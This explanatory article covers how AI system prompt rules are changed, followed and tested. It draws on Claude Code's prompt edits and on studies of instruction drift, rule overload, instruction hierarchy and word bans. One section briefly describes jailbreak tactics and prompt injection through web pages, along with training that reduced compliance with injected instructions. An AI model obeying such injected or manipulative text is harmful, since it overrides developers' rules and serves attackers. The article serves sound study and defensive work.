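In its April account, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It said it would continue the line-by-line ablations and had built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.

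Anthropic also added guidance for its developers to restrict model-specific changes to the intended model. The length limits were meant for Opus 4.7 but also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Restricting them to Opus 4.7 would have protected users of the other two models, but Opus 4.7's coding scores would still have dropped.

For any change that might trade away some of the model's intelligence, Anthropic promised even broader evaluations, a gradual rollout, and a "soak period" of limited use before wide release. Of these, the broader evaluations are the most likely to have stopped the brevity rule, since they are how Anthropic found the problem. More time in limited use might not have helped by itself, because the rule had already been used internally for weeks. A gradual rollout would at least have exposed fewer people to the rule.

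The list does not fully address a complaint from a Hacker News commenter, quoted by InfoQ, that Anthropic had changed the prompt after publishing benchmark results obtained with an older one. The commenter asked the company to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed". Anthropic promised to explain product decisions in more depth on X and GitHub but did not commit to announcing every edit. In July, Willison was still intercepting Claude Code's requests to read its prompts, and asked the team to publish them.

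In that conversation, Willison also asked whether the team could be completely sure that a prompt edit had improved the product. Wu replied that the team didn't have "complete confidence". It starts with outside evaluations it trusts and adds a larger internal set, mostly to test whether Claude completes a well-defined task. It was also building evaluations of behavior that annoys users, such as telling them it's time to sleep or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Wu said coverage was still incomplete.

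### The 80% cut and the measurements behind it

Shihipar announced the 80% cut to Claude Code's system prompt on July 1, less than three months after the length limits. According to *Field Guide to Fable* (Shihipar, 2026), the best system prompts around the time of the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet were short, with few tools and many examples. Prompts grew as models became better at following instructions, but Shihipar said the newest models work better with a smaller prompt again.

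Anthropic published more detail on July 24, including an old rule and its replacement. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Older models had often written incorrect comments without that rule, but it was wrong for complex code that needed a longer explanation. A one-line limit has the same weakness as a 25-word limit, because the right length depends on the task. The new prompt instead tells Claude to "write code that reads like the surrounding code" and to match how heavily that code is commented.

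The system prompt shrank by over 80%, but the total guidance available to the model shrank by less because Anthropic moved some of it elsewhere. Instructions for checking and reviewing code went into "skills", files that Claude opens when a task calls for them. Anthropic also deleted instructions that the prompt and the tool descriptions had both contained, and made Claude search for the full descriptions of some tools.

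The only published evidence for the cut is Anthropic's claim of "no measurable loss", which it made without giving scores or naming the evaluations. This claim is weaker than Shihipar's, because it means the newer models did about as well with the shorter prompt, not that they did better. In April, Anthropic had also seen no regressions from the length limits until it used a broader set of tests. It had promised better testing by July, so the later result deserves more trust, but outsiders can't tell how small a loss those evaluations would have detected.

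Testing such a large cut as a whole can also hide opposite effects. Deleting a harmful line might raise the agent's score by three points, and deleting a useful one might cancel that gain. Equal scores still justify the change, because a shorter prompt costs less to process and contains fewer rules that could conflict with the user's request.

OpenAI has reported larger gains for its own models. In its prompting advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes, the company reported that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% in a sample of internal coding-agent tests, while total tokens fell by 41 to 66%. This is better evidence that cutting a prompt can improve performance, but OpenAI described only a sample of its runs, and the quoted advice doesn't include the original scores or what was cut from the prompts.

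Anthropic now recommends a milder approach than its April rule for developers who want shorter replies. Its documentation for Opus 4.8 suggests asking for "concise, focused responses" and, if that isn't enough, showing the model examples of suitably brief writing. The Claude Code team decided to remove examples, but it was mainly talking about examples of how to use tools, which can narrow the approaches a model tries. An example of a short reply is meant to narrow only the style.

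A later Anthropic test, described in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, came closer to measuring the effect of outdated rules. Anthropic took a clean customer-support prompt and made six versions, each with one added fault, such as contradictory refund rules or an instruction to "verify twice". It ran all six on Opus 4.8, on Opus 5.5, and on Opus 5.5 again after an automated tool had revised each prompt. This design allows the effect of each fault to be measured separately, but Anthropic's chart shows only the average across the six.

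## How prompt instructions weaken or are bypassed

A model can stop following a prompt rule as the conversation grows, as more rules are added, or when the user asks for something different. A rule that forbids a subject can even make the model more likely to raise it. Rules can also cause problems when the model follows them. Claude Code, for example, got worse at coding because the model obeyed the length limits in its prompt.

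As with Bing Chat's bad replies, small failure rates add up over a long conversation. Suppose a model keeps a rule in 99% of its replies, and each reply is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in 50 replies is then

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. To get that chance below 1%, the model would have to keep the rule in about 99.98% of replies. Real replies aren't independent, because the model reads its earlier ones. If one failure makes the next more likely, the same average rate means fewer conversations with a failure, but more failures in each of those.

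### Drift over long conversations

Instruction drift is the weakening of a prompt instruction's effect as a conversation gets longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, measured it by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". For each round, the researchers then replaced the other speaker's message with a test question and had a short program score the answer from 0 to 1. They wrote 100 system prompts and averaged the scores over 200 conversations.

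Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly from their instructions within the eight rounds. The Llama model also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which it could only pick up from that copy's messages. Bing Chat's mirroring of its users looks like the same tendency.

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens. If a model spread its attention evenly, a system prompt of m tokens followed by n tokens of conversation would get the share

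m / (m + n)

If a model spread its attention evenly across all tokens, a 500-token prompt would get half the attention after 500 tokens of conversation and 5% after 9,500. In the part of a smaller Llama model that the researchers plotted, the prompt's share fell less smoothly, staying roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropping sharply between turns.

Researchers have tried three ways to keep a model from drifting away from its system prompt: repeating the prompt before the user's messages, increasing the attention it receives, and exaggerating its effect on the model's choice of words. Exaggeration worked very well in the first exchange but not in longer conversations. Repetition and extra attention reduced drift more, but applying any of the three more strongly also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Anthropic's reminders in long conversations with Claude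 resemble repetition. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried extra attention on their own tests in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* and saw little improvement.

Lost attention doesn't fully explain why models break rules, because a model can break a rule it can still restate. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) gave models a brief with fixed constraints, then pressed them to keep revising their ideas. The models could restate the constraints when asked, even while their proposals violated them. One AI grader found such violations at rates from 7.9% to 93.4%, depending on the model, and a stricter grader found more in every model. Reminders helped some models but not others. Asking a model whether it knows a rule therefore doesn't show a developer whether a patch will make the model follow it.

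Drift also tends to move a model back toward its unprompted style. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models through 100 turns with prompts that made them sarcastic or cold. The cold versions became warmer in all three models, and the sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially in DeepSeek and GPT. This kind of drift is a problem for a prompt patch because it moves the model back toward the behavior the patch is supposed to correct.

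### What the model has already written

A model's own earlier replies can also cause it to make mistakes. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 tasks in areas such as coding, mathematics and summarizing into pieces. For example, a math problem about making snowballs became five messages, and the first asked only how long it would take to get ready for the snowball fight. Another AI model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

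When a task was split across several messages, performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole task at once. The drop came from spreading the pieces across messages, since models did about 95% as well as before when they received all the pieces in a single message. The models kept most of their ability, with their best attempts (the 90th percentile over ten tries) falling by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early, and then relied on those wrong answers when the real details arrived.

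Repeating information recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 when the instruction came in pieces. Its score rose to 65.3 when every user message repeated the earlier ones, and to 76.6 when a final message restated everything. These experiments tested tasks that users revealed gradually, not rules in a system prompt, so the 39% drop isn't an estimate of how much a prompt patch weakens.

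Some newer models do better on the same kind of test, but not all. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 and found it was 0.193 for GPT-4o. Among newer models, it was smaller for Grok 4.5 (0.164) and GPT-5.6 Luna (0.137) but larger for DeepSeek V3.2 (0.211) and Qwen3-14B (0.224). They also reran finished conversations after replacing all the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged." On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51% of the failures into successes, but also 15% of the successes into failures. In a smaller comparison, padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so the content of the old replies mattered, not only their length. These results support Microsoft's decision to clear Bing Chat's history after a few turns, though they also show that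 clearing a history can remove something useful.

Style and format rules still weaken in 2026 models. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) collected rules that real users had given chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested 11 models on them in simulated 50-turn conversations.

| Rules in force | Average drop from turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
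| One, from the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, two more added later | 63% | 40% |

The last row overstates drift, because the model had to follow three rules at the end and only one at the beginning. Ten of the eleven models were open-weight, many of them small, and the other was a budget version of Gemini, so the strongest models might do better. The rules also came from the user, not the system prompt. When the simulated user replaced an old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then fell again, often faster than before. A fresh instruction therefore works well even late in a conversation, which supports using timely reminders.

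Clearer wording can help too. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents in a stock-buying simulation. GPT-5-Mini strayed from its goal under a vague system prompt, but followed the goal consistently once the prompt said to use the whole budget, including stocks the model already held. Most of the other models changed little.

### Trained behavior weakens too

Trained behavior also weakens in long conversations, which is one objection to blaming prompts for drift. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

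Moving a rule from the prompt into the weights does not guarantee that it will last, though prompt rules and trained rules weaken for partly different reasons. A conversation can grow until the system prompt is a tiny fraction of the input, whereas the model uses its full weights to compute every token. A trained rule can still weaken because the input changes as the conversation grows, and a model trained mostly on short exchanges gets little practice at keeping a rule 200 messages in. Li and colleagues (2024) similarly blamed drift on the mismatch between single-round training and open-ended use. Training on longer conversations should help, and it could also make models better at keeping prompt rules.

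The experiment with cold and sarcastic prompts suggests that trained defaults last longer than prompted styles, at least for tone. It doesn't show that a trained safety rule would outlast a prompted one. To find out, a researcher would have to train the rule into one copy of a model, put the same rule in another copy's system prompt, and compare the two over identical long conversations.

OpenAI's later publication *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes training the model to recognize distress, sending some conversations to safer models, and reminding users to take breaks in long sessions. In May 2026, OpenAI reported on safety summaries, which are text added to the model's input to note earlier signs of risk. With these summaries, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.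 The added text compensated for a weakness that training had not removed.

### Competition among many rules

A rule can also fail in the first reply if the prompt contains too many others. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model must write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. Each word counts as one instruction, and a program checks whether it appears. They tested 20 models from seven providers, and even the best included only 68% of the words when given all 500.

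The models' accuracy declined in different ways, according to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey of this research. Reasoning models such as o3 were nearly perfect up to a certain number of words, then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost accuracy early. Most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models dropped those late in the list noticeably more often than those at the start, though with very long lists the errors were spread evenly. A developer who adds each new patch to the end of a long list may therefore be putting it where the model is most likely to drop it.

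These limits have since risen greatly. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, reran IFScale in about May 2026 for its blog post *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models performed much as they had in 2025, but the newest ones included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000 words to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000, despite a dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but beyond that it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.

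A model that can include a long list of required words in its output may not reliably follow a system prompt with 5,000 rules. The model can work through the list one word at a time, and every word is always relevant. A typical prompt rule applies only in some situations, so the model has to notice when it is in one. Arize acknowledges that including words doesn't prove that a model follows every other kind of instruction.

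Conditional rules were much harder for the models of early 2025. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a text adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that". Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, followed a few rules fairly well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules increased, even without trickery or a long conversation. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did particularly well by comparison. The real system prompts the researchers had collected averaged 5.1 rules that a grader could mark as kept or broken, including unconditional ones such as answering only in English.

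Some tests give a model credit for each rule it follows, and others only when it follows them all. If a model keeps each of k rules with probability r, and the failures are independent, the chance that it keeps all of them is

rᵏ

If a model follows each of 80 rules 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all of them in 45% of replies. At 95% per rule, that falls to less than 2%. A model can therefore do well on each rule and still almost never produce a fully compliant reply. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, their format, and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. Kutomanov reports that five models produced almost no fully compliant replies at 80 rules, however the prompt presented them.

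Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini with rules that each replaced one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, or about half as many when every word needed replacing. GPT-4o mini is old, but the result shows that adding rules can make a model worse at following the others, even when the rules are trivial and unrelated.

Real rules can also conflict with each other, as Shihipar found in Claude Code. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) identifies such conflicts as an important reason why performance falls when developers add instructions, and presents a tool that scores how much a set of instructions conflicts. A developer could use such a tool before adding a rule, and might find that deleting an old one works better.

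Prompts for agents are especially demanding. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Even the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, according to Kutomanov. The IFScale reruns suggest that current models would do better, but they don't justify assuming a tenfold improvement on instructions this varied.

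### When the user asks for something else

A system prompt rule sometimes conflicts with the user's request. For example, the developer might require formal English, and the user might ask for slang. The model then needs a way to decide which takes priority.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI compared a language model to an operating system. An operating system gives some programs more privileges than others, but language models were treating every instruction as if it had full privileges. OpenAI proposed training them to follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict, and tested the idea on GPT-3.5 with three levels of privilege. The model was trained on artificial examples of conflicts, first by imitating sample answers and then by reinforcement learning. It learns a tendency to favor the more privileged instruction, whereas an operating system enforces privileges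 in code.

OpenAI disclosed little about its training data, but Mu and colleagues published a similar method in detail. They collected 1,850 system prompts, most of them from real chatbots, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about ten user messages for each. Half of the messages conflicted with the prompt's rules, and half were compatible with them so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They trained small models first on good replies to these messages, then on pairs of good and bad replies to the same message. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every test they ran, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini with its own hierarchy method.

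Training of this kind left large gaps in 2024 models. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,200 combinations of a simple writing task and two contradictory rules. For instance, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. A program then checked which rule the reply followed.

| Model | Follows a rule when it stands alone | Follows the system's rule over the user's | The same, with both rules labeled and ranked |
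|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 38.7% |

The models could follow these rules, but they usually dropped the system prompt's rule when the user contradicted it, and they rarely mentioned the conflict. In the last column, the researchers labeled the two rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and stated in the system prompt which one took priority. This helped a great deal, but real users don't label their requests, so a developer can't easily do the same.

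The two OpenAI models did best without labels, which suggests that hierarchy training had some effect. When GPT-4o pointed out the conflict, it followed the user's instruction less than 1% of the time. The models also had biases. All six, for example, favored lowercase over capitals whichever rule had priority. A system prompt rule is therefore weakest when it conflicts with both the user's request and the model's biases.

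Geng and colleagues tested only formatting instructions, where deferring to the user often does no harm, so their results are weak evidence of how models treat safety rules. They also don't cover the models of late 2026. More recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reported in June that no published method trained a model on more than three or four levels of priority, or penalized serious violations more heavily than minor ones. Three levels may not be enough, because a current agent may have to rank instructions from its maker, the developer, and the user, as well as text from tools and other agents.

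### Deliberate circumvention

Some users try to get the model to break a rule. They may claim an authority they don't have, as von Hagen did with Bing Chat, present a forbidden request as fiction, or gradually weaken the rule over a long conversation. An attacker other than the user can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, a method called prompt injection. These attacks all work because the model learns from examples which text to obey and has no fixed mechanism for deciding.

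For ordinary use, the failure rate that matters is the average over the messages people normally send. But someone who wants to break a rule looks for the message most likely to work, and can keep trying. A prompt edit can lower the average failure rate from 10% to 0.1% and still leave a few messages that break the rule almost every time. Even if no message had more than a 1% chance of working, someone who sent 50 could have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

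Training can make a model less likely to follow hostile instructions in the text it reads. Mu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on simple agent tasks in which some of the text contained such instructions. The original model carried them out in 4.2% of cases. After training on good replies it did so in 0.9%, and after further training on pairs of replies it never did. The trained models also completed more of the legitimate tasks. But these were the easiest tasks in the benchmark, and resisting a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that a model would resist new ones invented by a determined person.

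Reasoning seems to help a model find a rule more than it helps the model keep following that rule when challenged. In the same study, o3-mini did especially well at picking out the relevant rule from distracting text, but improved less on tests where users actively tried to override the system prompt.

In some products, users can delete the rule instead of persuading the model to break it. OpenAI, for example, showed Codex users how to delete the goblin line. When a failure would be serious, a developer needs a limit outside the model. If the software gives an agent no way to delete a customer's files, the agent can't delete them even if someone persuades it to try.

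### Bans that name what they forbid

A prompt that bans a word usually has to include it, and models tend to reuse words from their input, so the ban can backfire. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) called this the "Pink Elephant Problem", because people told not to think of a pink elephant find it hard not to. Models of that time were more likely to bring up a topic if the prompt mentioned it, even when the prompt told them to avoid it.

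The effect of a ban therefore depends on two opposing influences. Write o for the odds that the model uses the word when the prompt doesn't mention it. If seeing the word multiplies those odds by a, and the instruction to avoid it divides them by b, the new odds are

o × a / b

Banning a word in the system prompt also shows the model that word, which can raise the odds that the model uses it. The ban backfires if this effect is stronger than the instruction's effect in lowering the odds. Suppose, using invented figures, that seeing the word doubles the odds and the instruction divides them by 20, so the ban reduces them tenfold overall. A word that would have appeared in 10% of replies would then appear in about 1%, but a word that would have appeared in 99% would still appear in about 91%.

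This may be why bans on "Certainly" and on goblins could work while others fail badly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested 2,500 prompts whose natural answer was a single word, such as a question about the capital of France with "Paris" forbidden. The instruction clearly lowered the probability of the forbidden word when models complied, but lowered it much less or not at all when they failed. Naming the word sometimes primed the model to say it, but more often the ban failed because the instruction was too weak to overcome a very likely answer.

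Other text in the conversation can make the problem worse. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models not to mention something, then added related or unrelated text before measuring how accessible the forbidden concept was. The concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction, and the effect was stronger when the added text was longer or closer to the concept in meaning. Inside one model, early layers suppressed the forbidden word while some parts of the middle layers amplified it. If the same happens in products, a rule against a subject would be least reliable in long conversations about related subjects, where that subject would be most relevant.

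*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activity. A concept that the prompt forbade was far easier to detect than one it never mentioned, but harder to detect than one it mentioned without a ban. A concept detected this way may never appear in the model's reply.

Simple bans usually work. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time when that was its only rule, and included required ones 98% of the time. It obeyed a ban on commas every time. Kutomanov notes that in Mittal's experiments, which combined formatting rules with a second task, the extra task hardly reduced compliance with prohibitions, but greatly reduced compliance with rules about how to end a reply, which were the worst affected. This makes sense because a model can obey many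 prohibitions by doing nothing, but has to add a closing phrase. Long lists of banned words are harder to obey. Mu and colleagues found that adding one to a system prompt made their tests significantly more difficult, even for the model they had trained to follow such prompts.

A model that avoids forbidden words in 95% of its replies still has about a 92% chance of using one at least once in 50 independent replies. An occasional slip hardly matters for a tic like Codex's goblins.

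Developers can avoid naming the unwanted behavior by describing what they want instead, as Anthropic did when it replaced Claude Code's ban on comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. This works when one description covers everything the developer wants. It works less well for a single overused word, because a request for plain language doesn't identify "genuinely" as the problem.

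## Testing, versioning and releasing prompt changes

A developer can rarely tell from reading a prompt edit whether the model will follow it or what else the edit will change, so a careful team treats it as an experiment. The developer saves the new text with the reason for the change, and a second person reads it. The team then tests the edit and releases it to a few users first, with someone ready to restore the old version.

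A developer whose coding assistant keeps creating documentation files nobody asked for might want to add this line to the system prompt: "Do not create documentation files unless the user asks for them."

### Storing the change and its reason

The developer first saves the new prompt in version control, software that keeps every version of a file and records who changed it, when and why. The reason matters most months later, when the company adopts a new model and someone has to decide whether that model still needs the changed instruction. They need the reason to know which test to rerun.

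Developers often don't record why they changed a prompt. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Only 21.9% of the commits (saved sets of changes) mentioned the prompt in their messages, and about 70% of those messages were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Additions made up 30.1% of the changes and removals only 8.8%, perhaps because developers hesitate to delete a line when they don't know why it is there.

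Well-known coding agents have better but still incomplete records. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) captured the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, sent to its model. About 29% of updates changed the instructions or the tool descriptions. For the four agents with public source code, the researchers traced these changes to 496 pull requests (proposed changes that other developers can discuss before they join the product) and standalone commits. Developers explained why the instructions had changed in 48% of these cases, and in another 42% they explained only the accompanying code change.

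Developers gave no reason for 38% of standalone commits, compared with 7% of pull requests. Discussion may prompt them to explain their changes, or they may skip both the pull request and the explanation for edits they consider trivial. Safety rules are a particular worry because a later editor who wants a shorter prompt could delete one without realizing what it was for. When developers gave a reason for changing rules about permissions and risky operations, they cited safety in only two of 24 cases.

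### Why the record needs both the prompt and the model

Replies come from p_θ(y | s, x), so a test result belongs to one pairing of weights θ and prompt s. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, showed how much the pairing can matter. They gave five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 the job of labeling text as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts and two datasets. Some of their accuracy figures for 1,000 online comments were:

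| Model | Simple instruction | Detailed instruction | Simple instruction with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 86.2% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 (March 2023) | 76.7% | 91.5% | 73.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 92.8% | 77.4% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (September 2023) | 68.8% | 73.3% | 82.0% |

The detailed instruction was the right choice for the first three models but not for the last. The March and June models were both versions of "gpt-3.5-turbo", and OpenAI switched that general name from one to the other without a visible change for developers. Between the two models, the simple instruction's score fell by almost ten points, while the prompt with examples gained about four. A developer who had recorded only the general name couldn't explain such a shift.

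Ma and colleagues treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset, usually by more than five points. Accuracy is a poor measure for the comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic and a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9%, better than any combination in the experiment. But the results were similar with F1, a score that takes better account of rare categories. The models are also very old, so the sizes of these shifts are weak evidence about current ones.

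Developers of current agents still write separate prompts for different models. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, Codex has a prompt for each model generation and fetches it from a server along with other information about the model. The old prompt files remain in the source code, but the program no longer uses them, so someone who checked only those files would record the wrong text. OpenCode, another coding agent, chooses among nine base prompts by looking for words such as "claude" or "gemini" in the model's name, so switching models can change the prompt even if nobody edits it.

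The record should also cover text outside the system prompt. In the latest Claude Code release that Paixão and colleagues captured, the system prompt made up 13% of the request and the tool definitions made up 77%. They obtained the full text by directing each agent to a local server that saved each request. A developer who did the same before a release would catch leftover instructions like those xAI's software attached to Grok's prompt in July 2025.

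| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The finished request, including tool definitions | Software may add text that is not in the prompt file |
| The exact model version | A general name can come to mean a different model |
| Settings such as reasoning effort and available tools | They can change behavior while the prompt stays the same |
| Author, reviewer, reason and examples of the fault | A later editor can repeat the original test |
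| Test results, with the number of tasks and runs | A score without them doesn't show how small a loss the test could detect |
| Which models and products get the change | A rule for one model may harm another |
| A date for reconsidering it | Dates, product names and temporary rules go stale |

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of system prompts, found that some contain over a dozen references that will eventually go out of date. An outdated reference causes no error message, so a review date may be the only thing that prompts anyone to check for one.

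### What a second reader can catch

The reviewer should read the whole prompt, because a new line can contradict an old one. In one project that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied, a developer changed the chunk size for writing code from 400 lines to 150 but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end. Another prompt contained an instruction to write chapters of a meaningful length and a later one to "Keep it short!"

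The researchers had an AI model look for such inconsistencies. It flagged 205 changes, and two of the researchers confirmed 15 of them. The true number may be higher, because the researchers checked by hand only the changes the model had flagged. A developer could use a model the same way but would have to expect many false alarms.

Required approval would have stopped Grok's May 2025 edit, but even an attentive reviewer can't reliably predict how a prompt edit will change a model's behavior. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun documented prompt changes from 101 projects and found usable tests or example inputs in only seven. Four of those changes worked as intended, two had no visible effect, and one made the model add content nobody had asked for. Seven cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the shortage of tests means that most of these developers had no ready way to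 check their edits.

Some prompt checks don't require running the model. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) describes an agent project that automatically tests whether its prompts begin with a fixed header and put the system, file and user text in the right order. Such tests are fast enough to run on every edit. The study found that most testing in agent projects was still conventional software testing, while tests of how an agent behaves over several steps were much less systematic.

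### Testing the target behavior and everything else

For the documentation rule, the team needs coding tasks where users didn't ask for documentation, to see whether the unwanted files disappear. It also needs tasks where users did ask, because an assistant that never writes documentation would pass the first set. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends testing both cases and suggests building tests from real failures in bug reports and support requests. Finally, the team needs ordinary programming tasks unrelated to documentation.

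Those unrelated tasks matter because an instruction can help with one task and harm another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested this with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on three kinds of task with 30 cases each. Commey counted how many cases passed every check before and after appending a set of generic rules to the user's prompt.

| Task | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
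|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data in a strict format | 4 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| Answering from sources, with citations | 26 | 9 | 19 | 22 |
| Following format and refusal instructions | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

The new rules improved Qwen's data extraction, but Qwen lost 17 of its 26 passes on the citation task, while Llama gained three. A developer who tested only extraction with Qwen would have missed that loss. Changes of two or three cases could easily be chance, but Qwen's loss is too large for that. Commey used simple starting prompts, ran each case once, and wrote the prompts, tasks and checks alone, so the experiment shows that such a trade-off can happen but not how common it is.

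The average score can also rise while results for one kind of request get worse. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, 88% of the updates that improved overall accuracy made at least one correct answer wrong. In their second dataset, which contains discussions between software developers, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the total but accounted for 90% of the new errors. They recommend testing slices, which are groups of similar cases, and setting a limit on how far each slice's score may fall. *CASPER* (2026) builds on their work with an automated way to do this.

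Teams need two kinds of test suite. Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which contain hard tasks that the agent often fails, from regression tests, which it should pass nearly every time. Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move that task into the regression suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes freezing such a suite and running it whenever the model version, prompt template or document collection changes, then recording whether the team accepted or reverted the change.

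Running the full test suite on every draft may be too expensive. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compared 14 ways of choosing a subset of tasks on ten agent benchmarks. When the subset was a fifth of the tasks, a method that covers each task category gave the best estimate of the overall success rate on five of the ten benchmarks. No method was best at both estimating that rate and exposing failures early. A team could test on a subset while it is still rewording the prompt, then run the full suite on the version it intends to release.

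The tasks need checking too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, were broken. If those tasks give the same result whichever prompt the agent has, a prompt change that lowers the score on the other tasks by three points lowers the overall score by only 2.1 points.

### How many tasks a test needs

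Suppose the assistant passes 80% of ordinary coding tasks with the old prompt, and the new line would lower that to 77%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 on the normal curve, and (0.84 + 1.96)² is about 7.85.

If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks per version is

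n = 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The terms in parentheses are the variances of a single pass-or-fail result under each prompt. The difference is squared, so detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

Giving both versions the same tasks usually helps a great deal, because a task that both pass or both fail adds no noise to the comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired design. Suppose the versions disagree on 10% of tasks, with 6.5% passing only under the old prompt and 3.5% only under the new one. The net fall is still three points, but now

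n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870

The saving from pairing depends on how often the two versions get different results on the same task, and an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next even with the same prompt. If every task had an 80% chance of passing with the old prompt and a 77% chance with the new one, independently on each run, the results would differ on about 34% of tasks and pairing would save nothing. A team can estimate how much its results vary between runs by running the old prompt twice on the same tasks and counting the mismatches.

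Many test suites are much smaller than this. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a suite that runs on every change. With 200 paired tasks and 10% disagreement between the two versions, the team would detect a three-point fall only about 27% of the time. Even if both versions scored the same, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about ±4.4 points. A suite this size can therefore show no regressions despite a fall as large as the one that Anthropic's first tests of the Claude Code brevity rule missed. Small suites are still useful for detecting large effects, and Anthropic advises that 20 to 50 tasks are enough at first, when each change tends to make an obvious difference.

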